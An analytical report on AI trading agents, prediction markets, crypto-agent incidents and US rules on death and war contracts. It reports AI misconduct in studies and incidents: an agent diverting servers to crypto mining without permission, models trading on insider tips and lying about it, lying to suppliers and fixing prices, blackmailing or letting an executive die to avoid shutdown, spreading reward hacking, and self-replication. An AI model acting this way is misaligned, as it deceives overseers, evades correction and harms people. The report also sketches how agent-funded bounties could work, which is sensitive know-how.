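Every model lost money on Kalshi. Losses on Polymarket were far smaller, but the models also traded there for half as long and much less often, and one did not trade at all. Zhang and colleagues could not tell whether the models chose better contracts on Polymarket or just found better prices. The test version of Grok 4.20 won 71.4% of its settled bets on Polymarket and still lost money. A trader who buys shares at $0.80, for example, has to win 80% of the time to break even.

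The models' forecasts were not necessarily bad. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026), which describes an agent that trades on a live Polymarket account, cites earlier work in which leading models estimated probabilities about as well as the market but still failed to break even. A forecaster that is only as accurate as the market price has no advantage to trade on. An agent also buys when its estimate is furthest from the price, which is when the estimate is most likely to be wrong.

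An agent with no advantage then loses money to trading costs. Zhang and colleagues note that the gap between the buying and selling price is often two to five cents. An agent that buys at $0.50 and can only sell at $0.48 has lost 4%. If it does this with 15% of its account, it loses 0.6% of the account each time, and about 35 such round trips would use up nearly a fifth of its money. Arora and Malpani (2026) found something similar in *PredictionMarketBench*, which simulated trading in four past episodes from Kalshi. Careless trading lost money to fees and bad settlements, while a simple formula that accounted for fees could stay competitive. The language model they tested was small (GPT-4.1 nano), so the comparison is little evidence of how the best models would perform.

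Larger groups of agents have not done much better in other markets. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) follows 3,505 agents that traded their users' own crypto for 21 days in February and March, in a market of 12 memecoins (joke tokens). The system called the model about 100 times a day for each agent. The agents showed no ability to predict which way prices would move. A second group traded derivatives on Hyperliquid from June to August, mostly with pretend money. These agents lost money and did worse than a benchmark based on ordinary retail traders.

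These results are dated, at least for the older models, because developers have released much stronger ones since March. Even that month, Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 6% on Polymarket in a three-day trial with simulated money, though three days is far too short to rule out luck. The agents also had to forecast events they could not affect. An agent that can place the bet is enough for someone who plans to cause the event, even if it forecasts poorly.

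The blockchain doesn't show how much of Polymarket's trading is done by agents. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026) explains that the ledger records what an address did but not whether a person, a script or a language model decided to do it. Agents' share would have to be guessed from trading patterns, as Hodge did for x402, and his two estimates differ by a factor of more than ten. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* also surveyed ten crypto investment projects and found that only three had agents that actively traded pooled funds.

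### Incidents with real money and computers

In February 2026 a stranger on X asked an agent called Lobstar Wilde for a small sum, and the agent mistakenly sent a large block of the crypto token that fans had created in its name. Accounts of the sums differ. Marino and Juels say that the agent meant to give $100 and sent $450,000. Press reports said that the stranger asked for four SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, worth a little over $300, and their valuations of the gift ranged from $250,000 to about $440,000. The recipient reportedly got only about $40,000 by selling the tokens.

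Much of this disagreement comes from how people value a thinly traded token. Multiplying the number of tokens by the last price gives a huge figure, but selling so many at once pushes the price down, just as buying "yes" shares pushes their price up. Marino and Juels also write that the gift raised the price of SOL by 32%, but that is hard to believe of a currency worth tens of billions of dollars, and they probably mean the agent's own token. Nobody had attacked the agent, and the developer blamed a crash that had wiped its memory of what its wallet held.

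In March 2025, AIXBT, an agent that posts commentary on crypto markets, sent 55.5 ether, worth about $106,000, to a thief. Marino and Juels call this a command injection attack, which might suggest that the thief tricked the model with a message. The agent's maintainer said instead that the thief broke into its control panel and queued instructions to pay. If that is right, the model followed instructions from its control panel as intended, and the weakness was in ordinary computer security.

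A stranger incident occurred at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, where an agent mined cryptocurrency without being asked to and with no outsider involved. Researchers were training the agent, called ROME, by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many actions and the ones that earn a reward become more likely. Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Let It Flow* that the company's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers, and the team first suspected a break-in. They then matched the alerts to times when the agent was running its tools, and found that it had opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and diverted processors to mining, though its tasks required neither.

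The episode shows that an agent can start earning cryptocurrency with resources it had no permission to use, and that the people in charge may learn of it from a firewall. The agent took computing power and did not spend from a wallet. The episode doesn't show that the agent had a lasting desire for money, because training rewards a lot of trial and error, and some of what an agent tries will look purposeful.

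Most mishaps are less dramatic and less expensive. Mavrou describes two agents that spent 11 days asking each other for clarification and ran up more than $47,000 in model usage fees. One OpenClaw user claimed that his agent enrolled him in a $2,997 personal branding course after it watched three videos by an entrepreneur.

Only one well-known case has much in common with a bettor causing the event they bet on. Truth Terminal, a researcher's chatbot, received a wallet containing a memecoin called GOAT and promoted the coin to its followers on X. The promotion raised the coin's value, and the chatbot's holding rose above $1 million. Promoting a joke token is mostly harmless, and plenty of people do it.

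### Do models break rules to make money?

Researchers have used simulations to test what a capable agent would do if breaking a rule were the most profitable choice. Accidents and thefts provide little evidence about this, and simulations let researchers repeat the same situation many times.

*Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users When Put Under Pressure* (Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, 2023) describes the first well-known experiment, in which GPT-4 managed a portfolio for an imaginary trading firm. Its manager wrote that the company was in trouble and needed better results, and the model searched for good trades but found none. Then a colleague passed on a tip about a merger that was not yet public. The model had been told that the firm forbade insider trading, but it bought the shares in about three-quarters of the runs. In most of those runs it then gave the manager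 a false reason for the trade, and it usually kept to that explanation when the manager asked directly.

GPT-4 traded on the tip less often when it was under less pressure or when detection seemed more likely. It responded to *c*, in the condition for causing an event, much as a person might. The model is now several generations old, so the rate of three-quarters is out of date. The experiment matters because nobody had told the model to break the law or to lie.

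Later tests gave models a business to run. *Vending-Bench* (2025), by Backlund and Petersson of the start-up Andon Labs, had models order stock, set prices and pay the bills for a simulated vending machine over many months, starting with $500 and paying a daily fee of $2. The best models did well on average, but every model failed in some runs. In one run, the model closed the business, noticed that it was still being charged the daily fee, and tried to report the charge to the FBI as a cybercrime.

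In February 2026, Andon Labs tested Claude Opus 4.6 on a newer version of the simulation, with instructions to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. The model finished the simulated year with about $8,000 on average, a record at the time. It promised a customer a refund for an out-of-date chocolate bar and then decided not to send the money. It also lied to suppliers to get lower prices, and when it competed against other models, it organised them into a price-fixing ring. Andon Labs published these as examples, so they don't establish how often the model cheats. The instruction practically invited ruthlessness, and the model may have realised that the customers weren't real, but plenty of operators will give trading agents similar instructions.

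*Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., 2025), a study by Anthropic's researchers, tested for more serious harm by giving 16 models from several developers control of a fictional company's email. In the best-known version, the model reads that an executive plans to shut it down that afternoon and that he is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Telling the models not to do such things lowered the rates, but not to zero.

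The researchers had deliberately closed off most of the harmless options, so these results don't estimate how often agents blackmail people in real workplaces. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed someone in 55% of the runs where it stated in its reasoning that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of the runs where it stated that it was in a test. This is evidence against the idea that models misbehave only because they can tell that nothing is at stake. The motive was survival or loyalty to an assigned goal, not money.

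Cheating can also spread from one agent to another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, November 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means collecting the reward for a task without doing the task as intended. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after they saw a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent this, and the cheating carried over to new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

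Vaid registered the experiments in advance, which makes the result harder to dismiss as chance. The result concerns cheating on assigned tasks, which is far from fraud and even further from violence. But testing trading agents individually could make them seem much better behaved than they are when run together.

None of these experiments gave a model a bet that paid out if somebody was hurt. The nearest is another scenario from Lynch and colleagues, in which the executive is trapped in a server room without enough oxygen and the model can cancel the alarm that would bring help. Most of the models cancelled it in at least some runs. They could avoid being replaced by letting him die, so they had a stake in his death, but not a financial one, and the researchers called the set-up extremely contrived. Researchers would need a separate test to find out how often a model that held "yes" shares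 in an attack would help to cause it, or keep quiet about a warning it had come across.

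## What would an AI agent add to the danger?

No published test has yet given a model a bet on somebody's death, so the case for worrying about such an agent rests mostly on how the technology works. Marino and Juels make this case in the most detail, comparing an agent that has a crypto wallet with one that has a bank account and concluding that the wallet makes new kinds of harm possible. This leaves out the comparison between an agent with a wallet and a person with one, which matters more for markets on violence because people were offering bitcoin for correct predictions of deaths as early as 2013.

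### Four properties and three kinds of harm

Marino and Juels trace the new harms to four properties of blockchains. Sovereignty means that no bank or government stands between payer and recipient to stop money laundering or terrorist financing. Immutability makes payments irreversible. Pseudonymity hides people behind addresses. Trustless transactions let strangers deal with each other because a smart contract guarantees the payment.

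Sovereignty and immutability lead to a kind of harm that has been called autonomy, which nobody can prevent or undo. An agent could commit fraud on the blockchain, pay someone to do harm off it, or trade legitimately to build up funds for something worse. A fraudulent smart contract could also attract victims for years after its creator had gone.

Pseudonymity leads to what they call anonymity. Investigators may be unable to tell which agent caused a harm, or whether an agent caused it at all. That would also make it hard to count how often agents do damage. The harm they derive from trustless transactions, automaticity, is that an agent could recruit people more easily. Criminals struggle to hire one another because they can't rely on a promise or sue over a broken one, and a guaranteed payment removes much of that difficulty. Honest suppliers could also be drawn in, for example by selling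 computing power to an agent without knowing how it will be used.

"Autonomy" is a confusing name for the first of these harms because the word has two meanings. In *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey that Juels co-edited, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) explain that AI researchers call a system autonomous if it acts on what it has learned, while blockchain developers mean that nobody can tamper with it or shut it down. A wallet doesn't make an agent autonomous in either sense. It lets the agent pay without waiting for approval, which Allen, Anchuri and colleagues call automation, and ordinary financial systems can offer that too. The operator can still switch off the server. In Marino and Juels's argument, the unstoppable part is usually the payment or the smart contract rather than the agent.

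### From a pyramid scheme to a bounty

Marino and Juels illustrate the argument with a scenario in which an operator gives an agent some cryptocurrency and tells it to increase its holdings. The agent sets up a pyramid scheme in a smart contract and uses some of the proceeds to bet on the deaths of political figures. It then uses a second smart contract to offer a bounty for assassinating them, so that its bets will pay. The killer may never learn that a program offered the bounty, and may even act after somebody has shut the agent down.

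They offer this as an illustration and don't estimate how likely it is. The bounty is the weakest step because this agent is seeking a profit, so it has to win more on its bets than it pays the killer. A sponsor who hates a politician, by contrast, may be willing to lose money on the death.

In the market with a depth of $10,000 described earlier, an agent that pushed the price from $0.02 to $0.50 would spend $6,700 and make $32,200 if the politician died. If it offered $25,000 of that as the bounty, it would keep $7,200 after a successful killing and lose $6,700 otherwise, so it would need more than a 48% chance of success to profit on average. That is a lot to expect of a stranger hired to kill a guarded politician, especially when a public bounty would alert the guards. In a market a hundred times as deep, though, the same trade could fund a bounty of about $3 million.

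In the scenario, the agent also turns to murder after its fraud has succeeded. An agent that can attract investors to a pyramid scheme could start another one, which would probably earn more money and draw less police attention than murder.

### Can a smart contract pay for a crime?

Unlike an ordinary payment, a bounty contract depends on whether a crime took place and who committed it, which a blockchain cannot determine on its own. "The Ring of Gyges", a 2016 paper by Juels, Ahmed Kosba and Elaine Shi, showed that a smart contract could in principle reward a crime without the two sides trusting each other, and proposed a way for the culprit to prove responsibility.

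Someone or something must still check the proof against what happened. Allen and colleagues think AI could do this. In their example, a smart contract offers a reward for vandalising the Washington Monument, and a giant red balloon flown from the monument links the culprit to the crime. A simple program can compare two bitcoin prices, but it can't read a news story and decide whether the balloon was there. A language model can, if an oracle connects it to the smart contract. AI could therefore add to the danger in a second way, by judging whether to pay a bounty, even one posted by a person.

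Allen and colleagues describe this as a future risk. They suggest that oracles could use models that refuse suspicious requests, but accept that such models would make mistakes and that somebody might run an oracle without safeguards. Juels is chief scientist at Chainlink Labs, which develops oracles, so he has both expertise and a commercial interest in the subject.

An event contract avoids half of the problem. It pays whoever holds the winning shares, so nobody has to prove who committed the crime.

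There is little research on whether either kind of contract would lead to violence. In *Modeling criminal prediction schemes on smart contracts*, McConnell and Salinas found few studies of how criminal smart contracts could encourage crime in the physical world. They also consider how fraudsters could set up such contracts, which is a reasonable worry because the murder-for-hire websites were scams.

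### Could an agent outlast its operator?

Allen and colleagues call an agent that nobody can shut down an "unstoppable autonomous agent". Somebody might build one on purpose, or an agent built for ordinary work might escape its restrictions and copy itself elsewhere. They cite tests in which models made working copies of themselves on the same machine. Copying to outside computers was harder. Models tested by Black and colleagues could do many of the separate tasks, such as renting a server, but failed to complete the whole process, partly because they struggled with identity checks. Those tests date from 2025, and developers have released much stronger models since, so the results are weak evidence of what the best agents can do now.

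An agent that has no sponsor must also pay its own bills. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sets out two conditions for an agent to survive by itself. Its expected revenue must at least cover its costs, including the model, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. It must also start new copies faster than others take them down.

Agents may be close to meeting the revenue condition. Qu and colleagues cite a model that costs about a dollar an hour to run in some configurations, or $168 a week. They also cite an agent that reportedly earned about $200 within a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts. On those figures an agent would roughly break even, but the $200 figure comes from a LinkedIn post, and the income may not have lasted. The agents that traded real money on Kalshi in early 2026 lost between 16% and 31% of it in two months. Qu and colleagues accept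 that agents still make too many errors over long periods to support themselves reliably, but they expect this to change soon.

The smart contract holding a bounty's money is the hardest part to stop, and it needs no intelligence once it is running. It can outlast the agent, so the agent's survival matters less than one might expect. A surviving agent could still add money or replace a failed contract.

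### An operator who intends harm

An agent mostly adds convenience for an operator who wants someone dead. The operator could place the bet or offer the money by hand, as people did on the 2013 site, but an agent could keep an offer open for months, watch many markets at once and deal with strangers for the operator.

Agents can already do the financial part. They can send tokens and create smart contracts, and models have traded on Polymarket with no human able to overrule them. If a model refused to help, its operator could look for one with weaker safeguards. A human would still have to carry out the violence, and there is much less evidence that an agent could find someone to do it.

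The best evidence comes from RentAHuman, the website where agents can hire people. In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) examined the 303 job offers publicly visible on 20 February 2026. Software had posted 99 of them, possibly under a person's direction. The median pay was $25 per worker. The researchers found six kinds of abuse, including account fraud, impersonation, fake social media activity and paid reconnaissance, but violence was not among them.

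Mehta and Deshkumar found clear evidence of people misusing the site, but only suggestive evidence of agents acting in ways their operators hadn't approved. The site was also a poor place to hire anyone. Of 37 jobs marked completed, 35 had no record of a worker filling them. One of the researchers followed an Instagram page for a listed job and sent proof, but the application was never accepted.

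Workers see only their own task and not its purpose, so some might do a harmless-looking part of an attack without realising. Almost nothing would warn them that software was involved, since the site labelled 300 of the 303 posters as human, including every one that had used software. The person who commits the violence would know what they were doing. They would be very different from someone who follows an Instagram page for a dollar, and would want far more than $25.

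### An agent that only wants to make money

In Marino and Juels's scenario, the operator never asks the agent to cause harm. Qu and colleagues similarly describe an agent that tries different ways of earning money, finds that illegal ones pay better, and gradually does more of them. Neither paper reports an agent that went from an innocent goal to arranging violence.

The evidence for milder crimes is better. *SoK* (2026), a review of security in commerce between agents, cites evidence that trading agents can drift into something like market manipulation when their only stated goal is profit. Allen and colleagues cite work by Dou and colleagues in which profit-maximising trading agents learned to collude without communicating. These offences need no human accomplice because they consist of placing orders, which trading agents already do.

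Violence is different because of *c*, the cost of acting in the condition for causing an event. For a person considering murder, *c* is mostly the prospect of prison and their own conscience. An agent can't go to prison and has only whatever scruples its training gave it, so its own *c* could be very low. But an agent can't fire a gun. It would have to hire a person who still faces prison, and the payment would have to cover that person's *c*.

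This protection disappears when the harmful act is a message. The bettors who wanted Emanuel Fabian to change his missile report forged an email, offered a bribe and sent death threats. An agent with an email account could do all of that without an accomplice. Models have already resorted to blackmail in simulations by Lynch and colleagues, though not to win a bet. A profit-seeking agent therefore seems more likely to threaten the people who report or decide an outcome than to attempt an assassination. The agent would still need the victim to give in, but the threat does harm even if the victim refuses.

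Marino and Juels acknowledge that better training may solve much of this problem. Qu and colleagues expect training to reduce the risk, but not to remove it for agents that spend a long time under pressure to earn. None of this can happen unless an operator gives the agent a vague goal, money and access to other people.

### Agents that bet nothing will happen

An agent can also help pay for a killing without breaking any rule or doing anything that looks wrong. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a politician is killed this month, and "yes" costs $0.02. An agent estimates the true chance at 0.5%, so it buys 100 "no" shares for $98, which to the agent and its operator is a bet that the politician will live. Its expected profit is $1.50, a return of about 1.5% in a month.

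If 10,000 agents do the same, they stake $980,000 in total, as much as the sponsor in the earlier example, who wanted the event to happen. Anyone who buys the matching "yes" shares for $20,000 makes $980,000 if the politician is killed. The agents have then funded a bounty, though neither they nor their operators intended to.

The bounty could make the agents' forecast wrong. If it raised the chance of a killing from 0.5% to 3%, each agent would lose $1 on average. An agent that relied on past data wouldn't predict this, because no death market has been deep enough to show the effect. Even an agent that understood the problem would have little reason to withdraw, since its $98 makes almost no difference to the total. Training agents to avoid harm may not help much either, because each bet looks harmless by itself.

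There is some reason to expect profit-seeking agents to make such bets. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026), a study of trading records, found that low-priced shares on Polymarket paid out less on average than they cost, so people who sold them tended to gain. Polymarket charges its fee to the trader who accepts an offer rather than the one who posted it, according to Bitquery, a blockchain data firm. This favours sellers who post an offer and wait for a buyer, and an agent can wait for a long time.

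Automated trading on prediction markets doesn't require a language model. In April 2026 the artist Sterling Crispin released a free trading program called Nothing Ever Happens, which only buys "no". He had noticed that about 73% of Polymarket's contracts resolve to "no". But Protos reported in *This bot only bets ‘No’ on Polymarket* that he kept losing money. A high rate of "no" outcomes brings no profit if the prices already reflect it.

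There seem to be too few sellers of long shots so far. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026) found that the median gap between buying and selling prices on Polymarket was about 4% for contracts near even odds, but 13% to 18% for those under $0.10. The study suggests that traders are reluctant to post offers on long shots because they can gain only a little and lose a lot. Agents that cost almost nothing to run could supply the missing offers. Or they could be as cautious as people and withdraw their offers as soon as somebody started buying heavily, which would shrink the bounty. It is hard to observe which happens, because the blockchain doesn't show which traders are agents.

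A person still has to decide to kill, and on a venue like Polymarket, where the company picks the questions, someone has to approve the contract. On a permissionless market, where anyone can add contracts, an agent could also create the contract.

### Are these old crimes with a new executor?

Critics of Marino and Juels can point out that blockchains are less lawless than the four properties suggest, because the ledger is public and investigators can trace payments. Marino and Juels accept this, but answer that users can obscure the trail and that an address doesn't reveal whether its owner is a person or a program. The critics are right about many operators who intend harm, because an agent's first funds have to come from somewhere, and prosecutors have traced people who were trying to hide, including customers of the murder-for-hire sites. But tracing usually comes after the payout, and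 it doesn't help against the 10,000 agents that bet on "no", whose operators have nothing to hide.

Exchanges offer another point of control, since most must identify anyone who converts cryptocurrency into ordinary money. Marino and Juels reply that some exchanges check identities poorly and that stablecoins can increasingly pay for things directly. Their reply is stronger for agents than for hired killers, who probably need ordinary money for living expenses. Qu and colleagues list companies that already sell computing power and access to language models for cryptocurrency, so an agent may never need an exchange. They argue that central control can make self-supporting agents rarer but can't rule them out. This is a significant concession, because rarer agents would do less harm.

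According to Allen and colleagues, agents pay overwhelmingly in stablecoins, and the two largest issuers, Circle and Tether, freeze tokens when authorities enforcing sanctions ask. An issuer that learned of a bounty in time could therefore lock the money. Marino and Juels overstate their case when they write that blockchain accounts can never be frozen, and they acknowledge later in the same paper that stablecoin issuers can do it. They answer that criminals launder money through stablecoins anyway, which shows that stablecoins are hard to police but not that freezing is useless. Freezing wouldn't work if the bounty were in bitcoin or another currency that has no issuer, or if nobody noticed until the killer had been paid.

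The strongest objection is that every crime in the scenario predates AI agents. People ran pyramid schemes, bet on deaths and offered bounties without them, and Juels himself described criminal smart contracts years before language models had crypto wallets. Marino and Juels's comparison with bank accounts doesn't rebut this objection, because human criminals can use blockchains too.

For murder, the objection mostly holds. Smart contracts largely provide the trustworthy payout that earlier death markets lacked, but they do so for people as much as for agents. Agents would make people more willing to kill only by offering more money, but they could supply that money even if no one wanted the victim dead. A market on a president's death once attracted $23,500 in bets, and such a market could attract far more if thousands of agents were looking for a safe return of 1.5% a month.

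## Which event contracts does the law forbid?

AI agents can bet on a president's survival only if someone lists the contract. In the United States, a 2010 provision called the Special Rule lets the CFTC prohibit contracts on assassination, terrorism and war. The rule doesn't ban these contracts itself, and it applies only to registered exchanges and clearinghouses. Lawmakers worried about bets on death long before 2010, starting with insurance.

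### Insurance on strangers' lives

In eighteenth-century London, people could insure a stranger's life and collect if the stranger died. Parliament stopped this with the Life Assurance Act 1774, whose preamble called the practice "a mischievous kind of gaming". Under the Act, a policy on a life is void unless its beneficiary has an insurable interest in that life. The policy must name the beneficiary, who can recover no more than the interest is worth. For example, a merchant who had lent someone £500 could insure the borrower's life for up to £500.

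The Act dealt with insurance and did not ban bets on death. Courts still enforced ordinary wagers unless the judges found a reason not to. In 1771 they had upheld a bet between two young heirs about whose father would live longer. But they refused to enforce one in *Gilbert v Sykes* (1812). Sir Mark Sykes had taken 100 guineas from a clergyman and promised him a guinea a day for as long as Napoleon lived. When Sykes stopped paying, the clergyman sued and lost. The judges objected that the bet gave Sykes a reason to want Napoleon assassinated and the clergyman a reason to want Britain's enemy kept alive.

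American courts also came to require that people buying life insurance have an interest in the insured person's life. In 1911 Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that insuring a stranger's life gives the buyer "a sinister counter interest in having the life come to an end".

Insurable interest depends on who the buyer is and how much they would lose, whereas a ban on a kind of bet applies to everyone. Requiring an insurable interest still allows some dangerous policies, because close relatives usually meet the requirement. Stephen Allwine, for example, who murdered his wife, had a $700,000 policy on her life.

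The same requirement would remove nearly every trader from a prediction market. In the market on the minister's departure, a firm that stood to lose a contract could buy "yes" shares up to the amount of its likely loss, but almost nobody else could buy them. This would keep out most people who might cause the event for money, but also everyone who trades because they know something, and without them the price would be a poor forecast. US derivatives law lets speculators trade, so Congress instead restricted what the contracts can be about.

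### The Special Rule and Regulation 40.11

Until 2000, a US exchange had to show that each new futures contract was not contrary to the public interest, including that businesses could use it to hedge a risk or set prices. No contract ever failed this economic test, according to the CFTC. Congress then moved the burden onto the regulator. An exchange now certifies that its contract complies with the law and can list it on the next business day.

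Congress passed the Special Rule as part of the Dodd-Frank Act, after the 2008 financial crisis. Under the rule, the CFTC "may determine" that an event contract is contrary to the public interest if the contract involves unlawful activity, terrorism, assassination, war or gaming, or a similar activity that the CFTC has identified by rule. If it does, no registered exchange may list the contract. Senator Blanche Lincoln, who wrote the provision, told the Senate that it would prevent markets in which people could "profit from devastating events" and would also prevent gambling.

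In 2011 the CFTC put the Special Rule into effect through Regulation 40.11, which has stricter wording than the rule itself. An exchange "shall not" list a contract that involves, relates to or references terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or unlawful activity. The ban doesn't depend on a finding about the particular contract.

People therefore disagree about whether the law already forbids contracts on these subjects. In April 2026 eight senators, including Jeff Merkley, urged the CFTC to use its existing powers to prohibit all contracts on war, terrorism, elections and sport. The Pechanga Band of Indians went further and argued that the statute itself bars contracts on the listed activities. Susquehanna, a trading firm, asked the CFTC to replace the "shall not" with a power to prohibit contracts it finds harmful. The Coalition for Prediction Markets argued that a flat ban exceeds what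 Congress authorised. The CFTC now agrees with Susquehanna and the coalition.

The statute's wording slightly favors their side. "May determine" gives the CFTC a choice, and Congress could have written a flat ban instead. But a regulator can make such a choice for a whole category at once by writing a regulation, and the CFTC arguably did so in 2011. The CFTC replies that its power arises "in connection with the listing" of contracts, so it has to wait until an exchange submits one.

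No court has settled how the Special Rule applies to violence, because by June 2026 the CFTC had used it to prohibit contracts only twice, in 2012 and 2023, and both orders concerned elections. In a third case, an exchange withdrew its contracts on American football the day before the review period ended. The categorical wording of Regulation 40.11 may explain why exchanges seldom tried to list contracts on violence.

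### What it means to "involve" assassination

The 2023 order concerned Kalshi's contracts on which party would control each chamber of Congress. The CFTC reasoned that trading them was gambling on an election, which many states forbid, and that the contracts therefore involved both gaming and unlawful activity. Kalshi sued. In September 2024 Judge Jia Cobb ruled that "involve" refers to the event a contract is based on, not the act of trading it. She cancelled the order without deciding whether the contracts were contrary to the public interest, and the CFTC dropped its appeal in May 2025.

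The CFTC had wanted "involve" to cover the event and also other connections between a contract and a listed activity. Judge Cobb's narrower reading changes little for contracts on violence. Buying shares in an assassination contract isn't itself an assassination, so the event was always the relevant connection.

On 12 June 2026 the CFTC published a proposal to rewrite Regulation 40.11. Chairman Michael Selig cast the only recorded vote. Under the proposal, the CFTC could prohibit a contract only after finding that it is an event contract, that it involves a listed activity, and that it is contrary to the public interest.

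Under the proposal, a contract involves an activity if an event within that activity determines how the contract settles. A contract on whether Iran starts an armed conflict in the Strait of Hormuz would involve war, but one on how much crude oil passes through the strait would not, even though a war could cut the flow. A contract on whether someone will commit a murder involves unlawful activity, but one on whether a court will convict a fraudster doesn't, because a conviction is a lawful act.

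This test is easy to apply, but it depends on the contract's wording rather than the incentive the contract creates. Someone who bet that oil shipments would fall could win by attacking a tanker. The attack would raise the chance of a payout from *q*₀ to *q*₁ whether or not the contract mentioned attacks. A separate rule partly fills this gap by allowing exchanges to list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". But one damaged tanker would probably not change a month's total shipments by much, so the oil contract might well pass this rule.

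### Assassination, war and the Maduro example

The CFTC defines these terms broadly. Assassination would cover any intentional killing of an individual outside the United States. Dictionary definitions usually require a prominent victim, but the CFTC reasons that anyone who is the subject of an event contract should count as prominent. War would cover belligerent military activity and violence by organised groups, whether or not anyone has declared war. Terrorism would cover violent or destructive acts abroad that involve coercion or intimidation and have some relationship to a political or social group or ideology.

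The limit to foreign countries should not leave a gap, because a killing or an attack inside the United States would normally be unlawful activity, which is also on the list. One of the CFTC's own examples of terrorism, a cyberattack that cuts off New York's electricity, doesn't fit its definition because the attack is inside the United States, but the Special Rule would still cover a contract on it.

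Many contracts never mention a killing but could still pay because of one. The CFTC's example is a contract on whether Nicolás Maduro would be out of office. It would involve assassination unless its terms listed only non-violent causes, such as resigning or losing an election. Otherwise, killing him would make each "yes" share worth $1. US forces eventually captured Maduro, and a contract that covered removal by force would presumably involve war as well.

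On this reasoning, the contract described at the start, on whether a minister will leave office by 30 June, could also fall under the Special Rule, because the minister might leave office by being murdered. An exchange could easily fix this by listing the causes of departure that count and excluding death. But a firm that would lose business whenever the minister left could then no longer use the contract to insure against the minister's death.

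Kalshi's Khamenei contract had a different carve-out, which ended the market at the last traded price. Read literally, the proposed test could still cover such a contract, because an assassination would have determined when and how it settled. That would be odd if the aim is to remove the reward for killing, because this carve-out also removes it, provided the price hasn't already risen in anticipation.

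Natural deaths fall outside all of these categories. A contract that paid only if a politician died of illness would not involve assassination, although it might still give someone a motive to murder the politician and make the death look natural.

### Violence, secrets and the public interest

If a contract involves a listed activity, the CFTC would consider whether its price gives useful information, whether it threatens the integrity of the market, and whether the exchange can run it properly. For terrorism, assassination and war, the CFTC adds more specific concerns, including that somebody might commit violence to collect the payout. It treats this incentive as a reason against the contract, without estimating how likely such violence is.

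The CFTC is also concerned about leaked secrets. It imagines a private terrorism expert who comes across messages about a plot to kill a public figure, and it believes the expert should alert the authorities instead of trading on the plot. Hanson, by contrast, argues that such a trade serves as a warning. The CFTC has the better case here, because an expert who calls the police can give them copies of the messages. Hanson's argument is stronger for people who might trade but would never call the police.

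The CFTC concludes that all contracts involving terrorism, assassination or war are "highly likely to be against the public interest". That is nearly a ban, but the CFTC believes the Special Rule does not allow it to prohibit a category in advance, so it would still have to review contracts and make findings about them.

The proposal also covers deliberate harm in sport, which the CFTC would treat as gaming. Contracts on whether a named athlete will get injured would probably be contrary to the public interest, because they could reward people for hurting the athlete. The same goes for contracts on fights between players. Contracts on who wins a match would generally be acceptable, even in boxing, where hurting the opponent is a lawful part of the event.

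### Trading during the review

An exchange could list a forbidden contract and let people trade it while the CFTC decided whether to allow it. Under the proposal, the CFTC would have ten days after the listing to open a review, and then 90 days to finish it. It could ask the exchange to suspend trading but could not require it. The CFTC accepts that people may therefore trade contracts that it later finds contrary to the public interest, and calls this the inevitable result of how Congress wrote the statute.

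Suppose that on 1 June an exchange lists a contract on whether a foreign judge will be killed by the end of the month, and the CFTC opens its review on 11 June, the last possible day. The staff must send the exchange a statement of concerns by 26 June (day 15), and the exchange has until 11 July (day 30) to respond. By then the contract has expired, and if the judge was killed, the holders of "yes" shares were paid more than a week earlier.

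If the CFTC issues an order while the contract is still trading, traders' positions are closed out. If the 90 days pass without an order, the exchange can keep the contract. The CFTC can extend the deadline only if the exchange requests it or agrees.

The CFTC would have other ways to act sooner. It can halt a listing while it pursues an exchange for a false certification, for example if the contract is plainly easy to manipulate. It could also review contracts on similar events together and issue one order against all of them, which would discourage other exchanges from listing such contracts. An exchange that depends on its registration also has strong reasons not to defy the CFTC over a contract on a murder. The 90 days therefore matter most for contracts that an exchange can defend as political, such as one on whether a ruler will leave office.

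The public comment period closed on 27 July 2026. The 2011 wording, including its "shall not", applies until the CFTC adopts the proposal as a final rule.

### The DEATH BETS Act

Congress could end the argument over "may" and "shall not" by banning the contracts itself. On 10 March 2026, Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced a bill to ban them, the U.S. Senate's *S. 4035* (2026). John Curtis, a Utah Republican, cosponsored it.

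The version of the *DEATH BETS Act* that Schiff introduced in the U.S. Senate was very broad. It would have stopped registered exchanges from listing any contract that "involves, relates to, or references" terrorism, assassination, war, a similar activity or an individual's death. It would also have banned any contract that someone could construe as "correlating closely" with a death. That might have included a contract on who will be the next pope, since popes usually serve until they die.

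The Senate passed a narrower version by voice vote on 19 November. Under the amended text, as summarised in Project Euthyna's *Senate passes DEATH BETS Act* (2026), an exchange may not list a contract that expressly references terrorism, assassination, war or US military operations, or a similar activity that the CFTC adds by rule. It also may not list a contract that, at the time of listing, people would reasonably expect to resolve "principally based on the death of an individual". Curtis said in a press release, carried in the Standard-Examiner's *Sen. Curtis applauds Senate passage of bills* (2026), that the amended text does not change the law on other event contracts, including those on gaming.

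No regulator or court has applied either version, but the wording suggests roughly these results:

| Contract | March version | Version the Senate passed |
|---|---|---|
| Will US forces strike Iran this month? | Banned | Banned |
| Will Islamic State carry out an armed attack in Baghdad? | Banned | Probably banned, but the terms may need to mention terrorism or war |
| Will an elderly ruler leave office this year, for any reason? | Probably banned | Depends on how likely death seemed at the time of listing |
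| Will a spacecraft carrying astronauts explode? | Probably banned | Doubtful |
| Will oil shipments through the Strait of Hormuz fall? | Doubtful | Allowed |
| Will a minister resign? | Allowed | Allowed |

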